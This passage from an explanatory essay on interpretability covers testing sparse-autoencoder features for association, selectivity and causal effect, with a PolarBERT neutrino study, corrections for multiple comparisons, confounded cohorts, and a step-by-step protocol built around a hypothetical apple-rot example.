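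*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) combines these tests with unusual care. Neutrinos are particles that rarely interact with matter, and the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice records flashes of light they produce. The model PolarBERT uses these recordings to estimate the direction a neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on PolarBERT's last layer. They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets, one each for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, confirming them and testing their effects.

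They first tested association by ranking features by how well each one separated two kinds of events, then repeating the measurement on new events. Next they tested selectivity by comparing events that were alike in five other properties, including the number of light pulses and the total amount of light. Finally, they tested causal relevance by removing features, or replacing their strengths with those from other events, and comparing the effects with those of matched controls.

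The best feature found in PolarBERT responds to bright events with little noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91 on new data, and 0.79 after matching. But removing it increased the error in the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls, so PolarBERT hardly used this information to estimate directions.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second small network on the same activations to predict the size of the error in direction. The table gives the effects of the same removals on both tasks.

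| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, low-noise feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Noise feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 194 features that weaken as noise increases | −0.02° | +0.78 |

A change of 0.31 on this scale multiplies one plus the predicted error, in degrees, by *e*^0.31, or about 1.36. The bright, low-noise feature had an effect in all four SAEs, but the noise feature alone had a large enough effect in only one. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on the task, so a researcher has to say which output she measured.

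Removing one feature may have no effect because other features carry the same information. That explanation is less likely here, because removing the whole large group in the last row still had almost no effect on the estimated direction.

Another feature failed the selectivity test, but removing it raised the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright events with little noise and by 10.9 degrees on dim ones. Increasing it also made the estimates worse. The researchers think the feature keeps the activation in a normal range, and that the network doesn't use it as a measure of brightness when estimating direction. Ablating a feature can therefore have a large effect just because it disturbs the network in general.

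One direction in the activations matches no named concept and accounts for 98% of the direction estimate's overall sensitivity. That total comes from a minority of events, since the activation direction explained none of the sensitivity for the typical event. It reappeared on separate data and changing it altered the estimates, as would be expected of an unfamiliar concept. But it may be a useful summary of where the network is sensitive without being a concept that applies to one event after another.

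### Whether it tracks anything outside the network

Suppose researchers test all 82,525 active features in Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas for a connection with a disease, using the common 5% significance level. If none of them has any connection, they should still expect

82,525 × 0.05 ≈ 4,126

false hits. This is an average. Many features overlap, especially in neighbouring layers, so the hits will come in groups and the actual number could be much higher or lower.

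Even if 500 features really are connected with the disease and the test detects 80% of them, the researchers get 400 true hits and about 4,101 false ones, so 91% of the hits are false.

Dividing 5% by the number of tests, as Movva and colleagues did for their 20 hypotheses, would require a *p*-value below about 0.0000006. This makes even one false hit unlikely but can miss many real connections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues use to select features, instead limits the expected share of false hits. Researchers sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

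*p*ᵢ ≤ (*i* / *m*) × *q*

where *i* is its position in the list and *q* is the share of false hits they will accept. They keep that feature and every feature before it. With *q* at 10%, the 400th feature on the list needs a *p*-value of at most 0.00048. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, so heavily overlapping features may need a stricter version.

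A simpler way to filter out false hits is to retest the features on new patients. If the 4,126 false hits are retested at the same significance level, about 206 should pass, and about 10 of those should pass a third test. The new patients must have played no part in choosing the features. Several thousand cells from one patient don't count as several thousand independent cases.

Held-out patients from the same hospital can share a flaw in how the first group's data were collected. If the hospital stores samples from sick patients for longer, a feature that tracks storage time will pass every test there. An independent cohort, with different staff and equipment, may expose the flaw, which is why Goodfire and Prima Mente's small second group of Alzheimer's patients was valuable. But the feature will pass again if both hospitals store sick patients' samples for longer.

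An experiment can rule this out by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Researchers could divide each blood sample in two, store the halves for different times and see whether the feature changes. They can do this without having a name for the feature. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues similarly added artificial noise to simulated neutrino events, which strengthened the noise feature and weakened the one for bright events with little noise.

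### A protocol for one unmatched feature

Suppose the manager ranks 32,768 features by how well they predict rot, and feature 20,117 ranks first. It matches no defect on her list, and no description of it predicts its activation well. It is active on 1% of her photographs. Of the apples in those photographs, 30% rotted within a week, compared with 5% of the others. She wants to know whether the network uses an unfamiliar property of apples, and she decides in advance what results would make her stop investigating.

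1. **New apples.** She photographs 4,000 more apples, and the feature is active on 40. If it has nothing to do with rot, about two of the 40 should rot, and five or more would do so only about 5% of the time. She stops if fewer than five rot. A feature with a true rate of 30% would fail this test about 0.3% of the time. She needs no correction for 32,768 tests because she is now testing only one feature.

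2. **Control dictionaries.** She trains one SAE with a frozen encoder and another on a copy of the network with random weights. She picks the best predictor of rot in each, using the original photographs, and tests it on the new apples. She stops if either does as well as feature 20,117, because she would then have no evidence that the feature depends on what the SAE or the network learned. If the feature is merely missing from an ordinary retrained SAE, she continues, since rare features often are.

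3. **Known properties.** She compares the 40 apples with others of the same variety, orchard, size and degree of bruising. She stops if the matched apples rot just as often, because the feature would then tell her nothing about rot beyond what she already records.

4. **New photographs of the same apples.** She washes some fresh apples on which the feature is active, turns them, and photographs them again under other lamps and with another camera. She stops if the activation depends on the lamp or the camera, or disappears with the dust.

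5. **Ablation.** She removes the feature from photographs on which it is active and measures the fall in predicted rot. She does the same with 20 control features of similar strength on those photographs. If the feature were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect of the 21 about 4.8% of the time. She stops if any control has as large an effect. The feature might still be a useful warning of rot, but she couldn't say that the network relies on it.

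6. **Other orchards and another season.** She sends the network and the threshold for activity, both unchanged, to a packing house in another region. Staff there store the apples without knowing which ones activate the feature. She stops if those apples rot no more often than matched ones.

7. **An experiment on the cause.** A laboratory compares the tissue of apples that activate the feature with that of matched apples and finds a fungus in the first group. Staff put the fungus on half of a batch of sound apples, chosen at random, and treat the other half the same way without it. If the feature doesn't become active more often on the infected half, the fungus isn't what it tracks, and she drops that explanation. If it does, but those apples rot no sooner than the rest, she stops looking to the fungus as the cause of the rot.
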